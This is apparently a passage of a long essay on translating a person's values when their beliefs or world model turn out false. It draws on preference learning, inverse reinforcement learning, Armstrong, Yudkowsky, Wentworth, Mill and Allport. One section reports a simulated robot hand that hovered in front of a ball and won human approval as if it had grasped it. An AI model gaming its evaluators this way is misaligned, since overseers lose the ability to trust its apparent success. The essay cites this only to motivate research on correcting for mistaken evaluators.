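These studies were early demonstrations. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey the methods economists and computer scientists use to infer preferences from behaviour. The largest published real-world application they know of inferred travellers' preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips, and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 per cent. Even with this much data, a driver who avoids a road because she wrongly thinks it is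 closed will seem to dislike it, unless the method allows for her mistake.

According to Rawat and Rust, both fields still face the basic difficulty that several reward functions can explain the same behaviour. Researchers can identify beliefs when they can treat the rewards as known, as with tennis servers, who presumably want to win. They can also learn more about rewards by watching the same agent in two different environments.

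*Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought* (2026) describes a modelling language that can represent a person's false belief separately from what an observer knows. In its example, a box labelled as candy contains a pencil. An observer who knows this can record that a friend believes the label, and the model predicts that the friend will guess candy. In a reduced version of the language, the observer can at best attribute their own knowledge to the friend. The model then predicts that the friend will guess a pencil, which is also what three-year-olds predict. A translator that couldn't represent Fred's old beliefs separately would make the same error and conclude that he asked for an empty box on purpose.

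### Choosing between courses of events

Marklund and Van Roy obtained a stronger result for people who judge short clips of behaviour by bootstrapped return, which is the reward within the clip plus the person's own estimate of the reward that will follow. These people's choices can be used to separate their goals from their expectations, even if the expectations are wrong. If two clips end in the same state, the estimate is the same for both, so the choice between them depends only on the rewards within the clips. Comparing clips with different endings then shows how much the person expects from each ending.

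Their *alignment theorem* rests on two conditions:

- Some reward function, defined on states and actions, expresses which endless futures the person prefers.
- The person prefers one clip to another exactly when they prefer the future they imagine following it. They imagine these futures using a single picture of how the world works and how the agent will act, and in that picture a clip has no lasting effect on how much time the agent spends in each state.

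If both conditions hold, some combination of rewards and estimates fits all the person's choices between clips, and the rewards in any combination that fits rank futures correctly. False beliefs about the world change the recovered rewards only by adding the same constant to every step, which doesn't affect the ranking.

The second condition allows very large mistakes but excludes some beliefs about permanence. The theorem doesn't cover someone who thinks that a single sin leads to endless punishment and that the innocent escape it, because that person doesn't expect a clip's effects to fade.

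Marklund and Van Roy tested the idea on a five-by-five grid with two simulated people who both wanted a robot to reach the top right corner. One believed that the robot could leave through a wall and reappear on the opposite side. The learner recovered the same reward function from both sets of choices. It needed about 15,000 comparisons of three-step clips to reduce the typical error to 0.1, on a reward scale from 0 to 1. Learning was slower when the simulated people gave more weight to what would follow a clip, and faster when all the clips ended in the same place. The simulated people followed the model exactly, so the test shows that the method can work but not that real people choose this way.

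The method fails if people judge each action by how close it came to the best one available. Someone who thinks the grid wraps around would give the highest rating to stepping left at the left edge, and the learner would conclude that stepping left there is rewarding in itself. Marklund and Van Roy show that neither their own model nor the two alternatives they consider can correct this error.

For Fred, the method would use clips in which he can see what is inside the boxes. In the first clip he opens A and finds the diamond, in the second he opens A and finds nothing, and in the third he opens B and finds the diamond. Each clip ends with everything back where it started, so he expects the same future after each one, and that expectation doesn't affect his comparisons. If he prefers the first to the second and is indifferent between the first and the third, he wants the diamond and doesn't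 care which box it is in. He can make these comparisons even if he is certain that the events in the third clip will never happen.

But Fred must be able to understand the clips. If his model defined A as the box with the diamond, he would probably deny that the second clip showed box A. Marklund and Van Roy assume that the person's rewards depend on states that the learner can also observe. After a change of world model, the translator may have to establish this instead of assuming it.

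### When people misjudge what they see

A person can also be mistaken about what has already happened in a clip. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes an earlier experiment in which people watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. They sometimes praised the hand when it was only in front of the ball, because they thought it was holding the ball. Lang and Forré propose treating such praise as approval of what people believed they saw, so that the robot learns that it should grasp the ball, not just hover in front of it.

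They describe a course of events by the strength of various features and assume that a person's valuation adds these up. If λ is the strength a feature really has, ε is the strength the evaluator believes it has, and *R* is how much the evaluator likes it, then

$$\text{true score} = \sum_{\omega} \lambda_\omega R_\omega, \qquad \text{feedback} = \sum_{\omega} \varepsilon_\omega R_\omega$$

where ω runs over the features. If we know λ and ε and have enough feedback, we can solve the second equation for *R* and put the answer into the first.

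One of their examples involves computer code with four relevant features: security vulnerabilities, syntax errors, simplicity and validity. An evaluator misses the vulnerability in a valid block of code. If they don't notice a vulnerability in any block they rate, their ratings are compatible with any attitude to vulnerabilities, including liking them. Adding a block whose vulnerability they do notice removes the ambiguity.

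For instance, suppose the evaluator rates the first block 1, missing its vulnerability, and rates an equivalent second block −4 because they spot the vulnerability there. Then validity is worth 1 to them and a vulnerability −5, so the true score of the first block is also −4. A learner can therefore correct the old rating without asking the evaluator again. A learner that ignored the evaluator's beliefs would see two equivalent blocks with different ratings and might average them to −1.5.

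The correction depends on knowing what the evaluator believed, and Lang and Forré admit that knowing this exactly is unrealistic. They show that a different description can replace the evaluator's own if it can represent every set of values and feedback that the evaluator's can, and if the evaluator's feedback leaves no ambiguity under it. A linear translation from the new features into the evaluator's is enough to meet the first requirement if it gives the right result both for what actually happened and for what the evaluator believed had happened. A translator who mapped only the true features would lose the information needed to explain an old mistake.

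Lang and Forré suggest adapting large general-purpose AI models to provide such descriptions, but their paper is theoretical and doesn't test the suggestion. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) examines how errors in beliefs affect the rewards a machine learns from people's preferences. The errors it studies are in the machine's model, though, so the analysis doesn't show how to interpret a mistaken evaluator's preferences.

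### Agents that keep records

An agent's own records can make much of this inference unnecessary. Suppose a machine in Fred's position stores its utility for the diamond separately from its probability of 0.8 that the diamond is in A. When a better model changes that probability, the machine replaces the number and recalculates its ranking.

By contrast, a machine that uses *Q-learning*, one of the methods Rawat and Rust review, stores a single number for each action in each state. That number combines the immediate reward with an estimate of the best reward that can follow. After each try, the machine moves the number part of the way towards the reward it got plus its estimate of what comes next. If the diamond has been in A four times out of five, the machine's numbers for A and B will settle near 0.8 and 0.2. The two machines then make the same choice, but the Q-learning machine has no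 separate probability to replace.

The agent can still learn by opening boxes. If each try moves that box's number a tenth of the way towards the latest result, and the diamond is now in B 95 per cent of the time, B's number will on average have overtaken the other box's after five tries of each. That is quick enough in a game, but it doesn't help with a choice the agent makes only once.

Some versions of Q-learning also keep a *replay buffer*, a store of past moves and their results. If the buffer shows that the machine was rewarded only when a diamond came out, a translator can work out that the machine wanted diamonds. Armstrong's proposal to replay past behaviour would also be easier to carry out for an agent that had stored its old probabilities along with its choices.

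Separate records would also show which of the two descriptions of the grower was right. But the recorded values would still need translating, since a stored utility for "diamond" uses the old model's concept of a diamond. The records also help only if the agent actually used them to make its choices. Someone's diary, for example, may explain her choices with reasons she made up afterwards.

### Partial preferences

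A record can also include the mental setting in which the agent made a comparison. Armstrong's idea of a *partial preference*, which he sets out in *Partial preferences and models*, does this by dividing the variables that describe a world into two groups. The foreground variables are the ones the person is thinking about. The background variables are everything else, which the person assumes will stay within a normal range. If *y*⁺ and *y*⁻ are two settings of the foreground, and *Z* is the set of normal backgrounds, someone who prefers *y*⁺ to *y*⁻ judges that

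$$(y^+, z) \text{ is better than } (y^-, z) \quad \text{for every } z \text{ in } Z$$

In Armstrong's example, a person is deciding whether to walk or run home. Their tiredness and how they look to other people might be in the foreground, and the distance of the *Voyager 2* space probe from Earth in the background. The person can be badly wrong about that distance without it affecting their decision, although it would matter if the probe were about to hit them.

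A false belief about background conditions doesn't undermine a preference if the true conditions are still within the range the person took for granted. Someone who runs home to meet a friend has no reason to reconsider just because they greatly underestimate how many people die of malaria. But if the friend is in another city, the preference for running home was never meant to apply.

Suppose Fred takes it for granted that box A contains the diamond, instead of thinking it likely. His preference for A has the choice of box in the foreground and the location of the diamond in the background. The diamond is actually in B, a possibility he had ruled out, so this preference is no longer a guide to which box he should get. His other preference, for having the diamond, has the diamond in the foreground and applies whichever box it is in. A translator who stored both preferences with their backgrounds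 could set the first aside and use the second to rank B above A.

Armstrong says that people's backgrounds are implicit, incomplete and often wrong, so a list of choices won't reveal them. After finding problems with this definition, he replaced it with a *preorder*, a consistent ranking that can leave some pairs of options uncompared. He concedes that the preorder is a less intuitive picture of how people think. It also doesn't by itself record why a comparison stops applying, which a translator needs to know here.

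### Diagnosing one ambiguous choice

Marta walked home along a lake every evening for a year, although the path through the wood was 15 minutes shorter. A translator knows that there are no wolves in the wood and has to decide how she would rank the two routes now. Perhaps she would have taken the shorter path if she hadn't feared wolves. Perhaps she likes the lake enough to walk the extra 15 minutes. Or perhaps the path through the wood passes a tavern, and she is trying not to drink. All three explain her walks equally well, and the translator starts by giving them probabilities of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2.

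Then the translator learns that Marta once made a small bet that someone would meet a wolf in the wood that winter. Suppose the chance that she would make this bet is 0.8 if fear decided her route and 0.1 otherwise. Multiplying these figures by the starting probabilities gives 0.32, 0.04 and 0.02, so the probability that fear decided her route is now 0.32/0.38, or about 0.84.

The bet shows what she believed, but not that the belief decided her route. A better test is a journey on which wolves couldn't hurt her. Suppose a neighbour once drove her home in a closed carriage and let her choose the road. The translator puts the probability that she would have asked for the lake road at 0.2 if fear of wolves explained her walks, 0.9 if she liked the lake, and 0.5 if she was avoiding the tavern.

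| Evidence | Fear of wolves | Liking for the lake | Avoiding the tavern | Likely ranking without the false belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her walks only | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | Lake, by 0.60 to 0.40 |
| Her walks and the bet | 0.84 | 0.11 | 0.05 | Wood |
| The same, and she asked for the lake road in the carriage | 0.58 | 0.33 | 0.09 | Wood, but only just |
| The same, and she asked for the wood road in the carriage | 0.95 | 0.01 | 0.04 | Wood |

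These results depend on the translator's guesses. If people in Marta's village often bet on wolves for fun, her bet would be much weaker evidence, and her request for the lake road would be enough to change the conclusion back to the lake.

A note she wrote could settle the matter more directly. Suppose she wrote, before anyone questioned her about wolves, that the view of the lake was worth 20 minutes of extra walking. Then she should keep to the lake, even if she was also terrified of wolves, because the view alone justifies the extra 15 minutes. If she wrote that the view was worth 10 minutes, and never mentioned wanting to avoid the tavern, she should take the wood.

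## Values that grew up around a false belief

When Marta stopped believing there were wolves, she still wanted to get home, and she liked the lake as much or as little as before. Some false beliefs support much more than a choice of route. A person who decides that there is no God, or that no ancestral spirits are watching the household, may find that they had explained most of their views about right and wrong by something that doesn't exist. It is then hard to say which underlying goal a translator should preserve.

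### When a valued thing turns out to consist of parts

Yudkowsky's online Arbital article *Rescuing the utility function* starts with the principle that if something a person values, X, turns out to consist of Y, the person should by default feel about Y as they felt about X. Other considerations can override this default. Yudkowsky offers the principle as advice about what to value and doesn't claim that people always react this way.

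To illustrate the rule, Yudkowsky supposes that people value warmth for its own sake, and want the world to be warm as well as to feel warm. Physicists then discover that heat is the disordered motion of particles. Nobody gets a warm feeling from picturing moving particles, so some people conclude, with horror, that there is no heat and that their nerves have been fooling them. Yudkowsky thinks they have no reason for alarm, because heat is that motion and a hot bath contains as much of it as ever. Anyone who preferred a warm summer to a cold winter should keep that preference, and can learn to imagine warmth whenever they imagine fast particles.

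Physicists found that heat isn't a basic ingredient of the universe. The horrified people conclude that "nothing in the universe is warm in the way I cared about", but that requires a further principle, such as that only basic ingredients can be valuable. No experiment supports that principle. It is also an odd one to insist on, since human emotions respond to a picture of the world that people had long before they had any physics, and that picture was never likely to match the lowest level of reality.

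Yudkowsky concedes that consistency doesn't force anyone to follow his advice. Someone who no longer cares about warmth is consistent, and so is someone who values particle motion the way others value warmth. Neither wants to become the other. His advice is for people who are still confused, and he appeals to their sense that it would be silly to end the confusion by caring about nothing.

Value translation is less simple if one old concept covered two different things. Suppose someone valued the "heat" of chilli peppers along with the heat of a fire. By default, both keep their value after the person learns that they have little in common physically. But the discovery might lead the person to reconsider how much they value chillies.

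Yudkowsky's real concern is with happiness, moral responsibility and rightness, which people sometimes fear losing when they learn how brains work. He suggests imagining what you would have thought if you had always known the facts and nobody had told you to be upset by them. Reproducing the old preferences and correcting them give the same result in all these cases, because the preferences never depended on the false belief, just as wanting a warm summer never depended on heat being basic.

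### Caloric fluid and divine commands

Now suppose that the person had a theory. Chemists once thought that heat was a fluid, called caloric, which flowed from hot bodies to cold ones. Someone who accepted this might have concluded that caloric was what made warmth good. There is no caloric, so the default rule has no Y to pass the value on to. The Arbital article describes three ways to respond:

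- The person can give up caring about warmth.
- They can look for the nearest substitute for caloric and value that. Yudkowsky suggests electricity.
- They can rewind, which means going back to the attitudes they had before the false belief and translating those. They liked warmth before they ever heard of caloric, and warmth still exists.

Electricity matches the caloric theory reasonably well, since it also flows from one body to another. But a person who filled their house with electric charge would be no warmer, and they cared about caloric because they wanted warmth.

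The same responses are open to someone who held a divine command theory, on which an act is right because God commands it, and then stopped believing in God. Yudkowsky thinks each response is stable once adopted, but he expects a confused former believer to find rewinding most attractive, then a substitute, then despair. The believer began with feelings about right and wrong, formed a false picture of the world, reacted to that picture, and built a theory on the reaction. What came after the false picture was a mistake, and it need not be saved on the view that people should do what they would want if they knew the facts. Rewinding also requires less distortion, because it is easier to fit sympathy and fairness to a world without God than to find something else in that world to give the commands.

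Suppose Ruth held this theory. She ranked returning a lost purse above keeping it, and resting on the Sabbath above working.

| Response | The purse | The Sabbath |
|---|---|---|
| Give up the value | No moral preference | No moral preference |
| Substitute the leaders of her church for God | Returns it if they say so | Rests if they say so |
| Rewind | Returns it, because she felt sorry for people who lose things before she had any theory | Works if she needs the money, unless she likes the day of rest for other reasons |

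Rewinding goes further than the smallest correction would. If Ruth's desire to do what God commands was final, the smallest correction keeps it at full strength. But there are no commands for it to apply to, so the desire doesn't help her decide what to do with the purse. Rewinding goes back to feelings that the theory had absorbed.

But those feelings may be hard to find. If Ruth's parents taught her to pray before she could read, she may not remember any view of right and wrong that didn't involve God. A translator might still learn something from what upset her as a small child, or from cases where she was sure an act was wrong before she knew what her church taught about it.

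### The Hive Queen and private property

Yudkowsky next imagines aliens who grow up taking orders from a Hive Queen and who feel, without any theory, that she knows everything. Then one of them begins to suspect that she doesn't. The alien has no earlier attitude to go back to, because its species evolved with the feeling that she knows everything.

That leaves giving up or finding the best available fit. The aliens could accept orders from a Queen who knows a great deal but not everything, or they could try to build a superintelligent Queen who would know as much as possible. (Yudkowsky thinks they would more probably just ask the Queen what to do.)

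These two solutions can conflict. Suppose the Queen orders a tunnel to the north, and a surveyor discovers that it will flood. A better-informed Queen would have ordered one to the south. An alien who accepts orders from a fallible Queen digs north, and one who wants to do what an all-knowing Queen would command digs south. The aliens' past rankings can't settle which way to dig, because while they believed the Queen knew everything, they saw no difference between her orders and those of an all-knowing Queen. De Blanc's corridor agent had the same problem with "the right end" and "three steps from the left end".

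For such aliens, a translator may have to accept that the old attitude supports both solutions. The aliens' other values might settle the choice between them. If they obeyed partly because the Queen's orders kept the hive alive, they have a reason to dig south.

In Yudkowsky's example, by contrast, Alice's past contains no factual mistake to undo. Alice believes in private property. She thinks that ownership can pass only by consent, and that taking things without consent cheats people of what they have earned. She started with ordinary feelings about owning things and deserving rewards, and her parents told her, correctly, that East Germany's economy did worse than West Germany's. She never believed that objects carry tiny labels naming their owners. One day she realises that property consists of atoms, and that her own body is always exchanging gases with an atmosphere that belongs to the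 public. She then wonders whether anybody can own an atom.

Alice could give up on ownership, rewind and work out from scratch what to do with her feelings about it, or keep her theory and say that she owns a changing collection of carbon atoms. Yudkowsky doesn't think it's obvious that she should rewind, because her reasoning contained no false statement of fact, as far as she can tell, and the theory carries over to the new physics without much difficulty. He says only that keeping the theory is a plausible option, and sets aside whether it is right.

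None of Alice's arguments depended on her body having a fixed boundary, just as a person's claim to a house doesn't depend on which air molecules are inside it. This is true even if she was mistaken to take a fixed boundary for granted.

A translator therefore needs to work out which steps in the person's reasoning used the false belief. If someone had forged the East German figures, Alice would have to go back only as far as the point where she relied on them, not to the feelings she had as a baby, and see how much of her theory she would still accept.

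### Caring about ghosts

In *The Pointers Problem*, Wentworth (2020) argues that people's values concern things their models infer, such as trees and other people, rather than the light that reaches their eyes. Some of these inferred things match patterns in the world. Even an alien could notice that examining one tree gives information about others. But the concept of a ghost probably matches nothing, so a value about ghosts may have nothing to apply to. If a person wants ghosts to actually be happy, not just seem happy, what should an AI that is trying to help do when there are no ghosts?

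Demski's first reaction, in his reply *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations* (2021), is that there seems to be no difficulty, because if there are no ghosts, none of them is unhappy. Suppose a person's utility for an outcome is the sum of a part that depends on ghosts and a part that depends on everything else. If no available option contains ghosts, the first part is the same for every option, so it doesn't affect any comparison between them. The translator can leave the value in place and needn't look for the nearest thing to a ghost. The child's wish for Santa to have a nice Christmas works in much the same way.

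Demski then makes the example harder by supposing that nearly everyone you know tries to please the ghosts of their ancestors. You explain why honesty, hard work and not murdering your relatives matter by appealing to what the ghosts would want, so learning that there are no ghosts would affect most of your moral outlook. An AI might still handle this well enough if your present beliefs and values already determined how you would respond to the news.

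In the final version, you don't trust your own response. You would become confused, and you would eventually find something to believe and something to do. But looking ahead, you don't think that whatever you ended up doing would show what you really value. Demski describes three ways you might react:

- You stop explaining things by ghosts but otherwise keep your values, so that lying is still bad.
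- You drop every value that you used to explain by ghosts. You keep physical pleasure, beauty and dancing (though not at ceremonies), and no longer care much about truth, family or hard work.
- You keep some of the values and drop others, perhaps by asking which ones you would have come to hold anyway and which ones the belief in ghosts had distorted.

The second reaction resembles giving up in the Arbital article, and the third resembles rewinding. Demski's list doesn't include looking for a substitute, but someone might still honour their ancestors in a looser sense, by asking what they would have wanted when they were alive.

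Demski's first reaction is new, and it comes closest to reproducing past rankings. It looks attractive for a value like honesty. But suppose you also burned a tenth of your food as an offering and refused to speak to a cousin because the ancestors had cursed him. If you kept all your old rankings and dropped only the explanation, you would go on burning food and avoiding your cousin for no reason.

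The selective reaction avoids this, but it requires knowing what you would have valued if nobody had told you about ghosts. That may have no definite answer, because it depends on what people would have told you instead. Demski says you need philosophical help. A translator can at least separate the easier cases. Your neighbours' trust depends on your honesty whether or not ghosts exist, but the burnt food was meant to benefit only the ghosts.

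### Means that become ends

Rewinding, as described so far, treats a person's original attitudes as the ones worth translating. But people also acquire new ends, sometimes from things they first wanted only as means. Mill, in *Utilitarianism* (1863), gives the example of money. He says it is no more desirable in itself than a heap of shiny pebbles, yet some people want to own it more than they want to spend it, and their desire for it keeps growing while their desire for the things it buys declines. He says the same of power, fame and virtue.

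Mill believed that people desire nothing except happiness, so he had to explain how anyone could want money for its own sake. He answered that money has become part of such people's happiness. G. E. Moore, in the chapter *Hedonism* of *Principia Ethica* (1903), objects that this plainly contradicts Mill's argument, because people who want money and virtue as ends in themselves want something besides pleasure.

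A translator doesn't have to settle that dispute, but can use Mill's remark that owning money makes the miser happy, or that the miser thinks it would. If the miser only thinks so, his desire may rest on a false belief about himself, and he might stop wanting money once he learned that having it made him no happier. If he would still want it after learning this, the desire doesn't depend on a belief about happiness.

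Mill thinks that life would be poor if people couldn't acquire new pleasures in this way. But he accepts the love of money, power and fame only up to the point where they do more harm than good to the general happiness, while he wants people to love virtue as strongly as possible. He therefore judges an acquired desire by its effects and not by how it began. A translator can use that standard only if the person being translated shares it. If a translator applied it to a miser who doesn't care about the general happiness, the miser would get someone else's values.

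Psychologists later tried to explain such changes. Allport (1937), in *The Functional Autonomy of Motives*, argues that adult motives grow out of earlier ones and then continue without them. A sailor who first went to sea to earn a living may still long for it after becoming a rich banker. A musician who started practising because someone insulted his playing may come to love his instrument more than anything else. A mother who at first looked after an unwanted child for fear of the neighbours may later stick by him when he is a criminal and the neighbours blame her for it. Allport calls the remaining bond between the old and new motives "historical, not functional".

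Some of his evidence comes from animals. In one experiment, a researcher put an irritating coating on rats' ears twice, four days apart. A month after the experiment began, the ears showed no trace of irritation under a microscope, but the rats were still scratching far more than untreated ones. In another, rats that had learned a long route to a goal kept using it for a time after learning a short one.

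The psychologist William McDougall had objected to an earlier version of the idea. If means could turn into motives, he asked, why don't people develop a passion for walking or getting dressed, which they practise every day? Allport replies that a skill motivates people only while they are still trying to master it. Nobody fully masters art, science or love, so these can hold someone's interest for life.

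Allport's cases show that motives can outlast their causes. But he relies heavily on everyday stories, and few of the people in them had made a factual error. The banker, for example, was right that sailing would earn him a living. The green tea drinker from earlier is a more useful example for a translator, because she started drinking it due to a false belief about colds and came to like the taste.

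Allport also uses his principle to explain phobias and compulsions. He mentions a man who traced his terror to a childhood fright from a locomotive but remained just as terrified after he understood this. So a motive's independence can't be enough reason for a translator to preserve it, or the translator would have to preserve the man's phobia as well as the musician's love of music. Mill similarly says that, out of habit, people often keep doing things they no longer want for any reason, and that a habit gives no presumption that the thing is good in itself. The musician differs from the frightened man because he is glad of his motive, while the frightened man wants to be rid of his.

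### Does a false origin discredit a value?

Yudkowsky mentions opposition to slavery, a conviction that far more people share and that may also have begun with an error. Christian theology contributed to its growth. Some people came to think slavery wrong because they believed that God had created all human souls equal and loved them equally. If there are no souls, does that count against their conviction?

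The argument that it does might go like this:

1. These people came to oppose slavery only because they believed in equal souls.
2. That belief is false.
3. If someone holds a value only because of a false belief, the value has no support.
4. So their opposition to slavery has no support, and a faithful translation should drop it.

Philosophers call arguments of this kind *debunking arguments*. *Why the Genetic Fallacy Is Not a Fallacy*, a 2021 post on the American Philosophical Association's blog, defines them as attempts to undermine a belief or practice by exposing where it came from. The usual complaint is that they commit the *genetic fallacy*. The post's example of the fallacy is an argument against smoking bans on the ground that Nazi Germany had one. That argument fails because the evidence that smoking is harmful is overwhelming, and people would have found it without the Nazis.

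But not every appeal to origins is a mistake. *Genetic Fallacy* (2018), a chapter in a handbook of bad arguments, defines the fallacy as drawing a conclusion *solely* from a claim's origin, and says only that the origin *may* be irrelevant to whether the claim is true. Ward (2010), in *The Value of Genetic Fallacies*, connects the charge of genetic fallacy with the distinction between how someone came to a belief and what justifies it, which became standard after Hans Reichenbach's 1938 book. Arguments from origin go wrong when they confuse the two.

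The argument about slavery invites this confusion because "only because" can refer to how a value began or to what supports it now. Premise 1 is the historical claim that these people would never have come to oppose slavery without the belief in souls. Premise 3 is plausible if "only because" means that nothing else supports the value now. But an abolitionist who has since read accounts of slaves' lives, or met people who escaped, has other grounds for opposing slavery. Premise 3 is false if we read it historically too, as the banker who loves the sea shows. We could read both premises as claims about the present, but then Premise 1 would need evidence that the history doesn't provide.

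Still, a translator can use the history to decide what to examine. It would be sensible to ask what the abolitionist's conviction rests on today, just as a man who learns that a hypnotist persuaded him a bridge was safe should check the bridge.

There is a deeper difference between the belief about the bridge and the love of the sea. The hypnotist's suggestion is a bad basis for a belief because it had no connection with the state of the bridge. The same worry applies to a value only if there is something the value was supposed to get right. On Hume's view, a passion doesn't represent anything, so a false origin can't make it inaccurate. Someone who thinks there are moral facts can say that the belief in equal souls may have led people to the truth about slavery by luck, and that they need a better reason to think they have reached it. But this is a reason to look for further grounds, which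 the abolitionist can easily find.

The argument works better against the man who came to want Joe to suffer because he thought Joe had injured him, and who still wants it. He can now offer nothing to support this desire except the desire itself.

### Endorsing a value after learning its history

A natural next step is to tell the person how they came by the value and ask whether they still accept it. Philosophers of autonomy have studied tests like this, though they ask what makes a desire truly a person's own. Weimer (2014) writes in *Autonomy and History* that many of them think the desire must have the right kind of history, which usually means proper origins.

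Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, quotes John Christman's account of autonomy. On this account, a person is autonomous with respect to a desire if they didn't resist its development when they paid attention to it, or wouldn't have resisted if they had paid attention. The lack of resistance can't be due to anything that inhibits self-reflection, and the reflection must be at least minimally rational and free of self-deception.

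Christman's test concerns the process by which someone came to hold a value, but a person can dislike the process and value the result. *Defending Historical Autonomy* (Christman, 1993) gives the example of someone who loves being able to play the piano but hates the methods of their crotchety old teacher, and lists this among the problems that remain for Christman's account. An abolitionist who has given up religion could be in the same position. She might have resisted the sermons that formed her if she had known then what she knows now, and yet be appalled at the thought of no longer minding slavery. For translating values, her attitude to the conviction seems more important than her attitude to the sermons.

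Christman also admits that many chance factors could affect what someone would have done on reflection. This is less of a problem when the person can answer for themselves. A translator with only old records has to guess, and its guess may depend on how it imagines telling the person that the belief was false.

Asking people what they endorse has another weakness, since they may use the value in question to answer. Allport mentions the prisoner who comes to love his shackles. If we tell him how this happened, he may say he is grateful for it. Christman's second condition excludes him if captivity has damaged his ability to reflect, but not if he reflects clearly and starts from what he now loves. Each of Yudkowsky's stable agents likewise approves of being the way it is.

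A translator can reduce this problem by asking the person to judge the value by the other things they care about. The abolitionist can point to the suffering of slaves and the separation of families. The man who hates Joe also objects to hurting innocent people, and that objection counts against his hatred. The prisoner may remember that he used to care about seeing his children, and perhaps still does.

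But the translator shouldn't require every value to have support from other values. The banker's longing for the sea may serve nothing else he wants. If he knows how it began, enjoys it and doesn't object to it, the translator shouldn't remove it for lack of a further reason, since no final desire has one.

### Which moral theories should a translator keep?

People don't have time to inspect every value in this way, so a translator working for many people would need a general policy. The Arbital article describes three that Yudkowsky thinks might be reasonable for a superintelligent machine instructed to work out what somebody would want. The machine could keep people's explicit moral theories unless this requires an enormous stretch. It could distrust theories reached by fragile reasoning, even if they would be easy to carry over. Or it could start again from people's feelings and intuitions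 alone.

The table applies these rules to the examples above. Some of the entries depend on judgement.

| Theory | Keep unless it is a great stretch | Distrust fragile reasoning | Use only intuitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caloric is what makes warmth good | Drop it | Drop it | Drop it and keep the liking for warmth |
| An act is right because God commands it | Drop it | Drop it | Drop it and keep feelings such as sympathy |
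| Property may pass only by consent | Keep it | Keep it if Alice's reasoning was sound | Work it out again from feelings about owning and deserving |
| Everyone has equal rights, because all souls are equal | Keep the rights without the souls | Doubtful, if the original argument is the one that counts | Keep it only if sympathy and fairness lead there again |

Yudkowsky gives two arguments for keeping theories where possible. The first is that Alice's new outlook should resemble her old one as closely as possible, unless the translator is clearly correcting an error. Suppose she used to think that rightness was an irreducible property of certain acts, then gives up that idea, so that even her word "should" needs translating. Throwing out all her moral opinions because they contained that word would be a great overreaction. The second argument is that Alice asked for help. If her theory involved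 no factual mistake, she won't feel helped by someone who discards a view she cherishes and rebuilds her morality from her emotions.

Both arguments make an exception for errors, so neither protects a theory that did rest on a factual mistake. They support keeping Alice's views on property much better than they support keeping Ruth's Sabbath.

Yudkowsky considers the opposing argument that people are very bad at constructing moral theories. On this view, the great majority of moral theories held today are incoherent, evil or both, and people often choose a theory because it favors the right group. A machine that tried to preserve them all would never reach a consistent result. If that is right, though, it supports sorting theories by quality better than it supports discarding them all.

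Yudkowsky uses the anti-slavery example to argue against relying on intuitions alone. Babies aren't born believing that every thinking being has rights. People reached that idea through a long history that included factual mistakes, and they might not reach it again. He compares throwing out explicit theories to throwing out our brains and rerunning natural selection in the hope of getting better emotions.

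The same example is a problem for the middle rule. The argument from equal souls to equal rights had a false premise, so a translator that judged a conviction by the argument that first produced it would have to distrust the belief in equal rights. The rule is more attractive if the translator considers the best grounds the person has now, but then the translator has to know much more about the person than where their theory came from.

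Yudkowsky's last argument is that nobody can choose between the rules without seeing what they produce. Starting from raw emotions might produce selfish and rather angry people. Preserving explicit theories might produce a jumble of claims about who is going to Hell and why capitalism is bad. Since we can't compute the results, he considers letting one person look at them and decide only which rule to use, rejecting the one that horrifies them.

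He also raises an objection to this method. Ancient Greeks might have recoiled too if they had seen how little people would later value a glorious death in battle, and they would then have rejected the outcome we consider better.

The objection is weaker against value translation than against a theory of what is right. It assumes that the Greeks would have chosen wrongly, but by their own standards they wouldn't have. If the task is to restate what a particular Greek valued, his horror is some evidence that the translation has lost something he cared about.

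The Greek's objection isn't conclusive evidence, because his admiration for death in battle may itself have rested on a mistake. So anyone reviewing the results should first know the relevant facts, and say what they object to. If the Greek complains that people have forgotten how the gods reward the brave, the translator can tell him that there are no such gods and ask again. But there may be no error to correct if he complains that people no longer admire courage.
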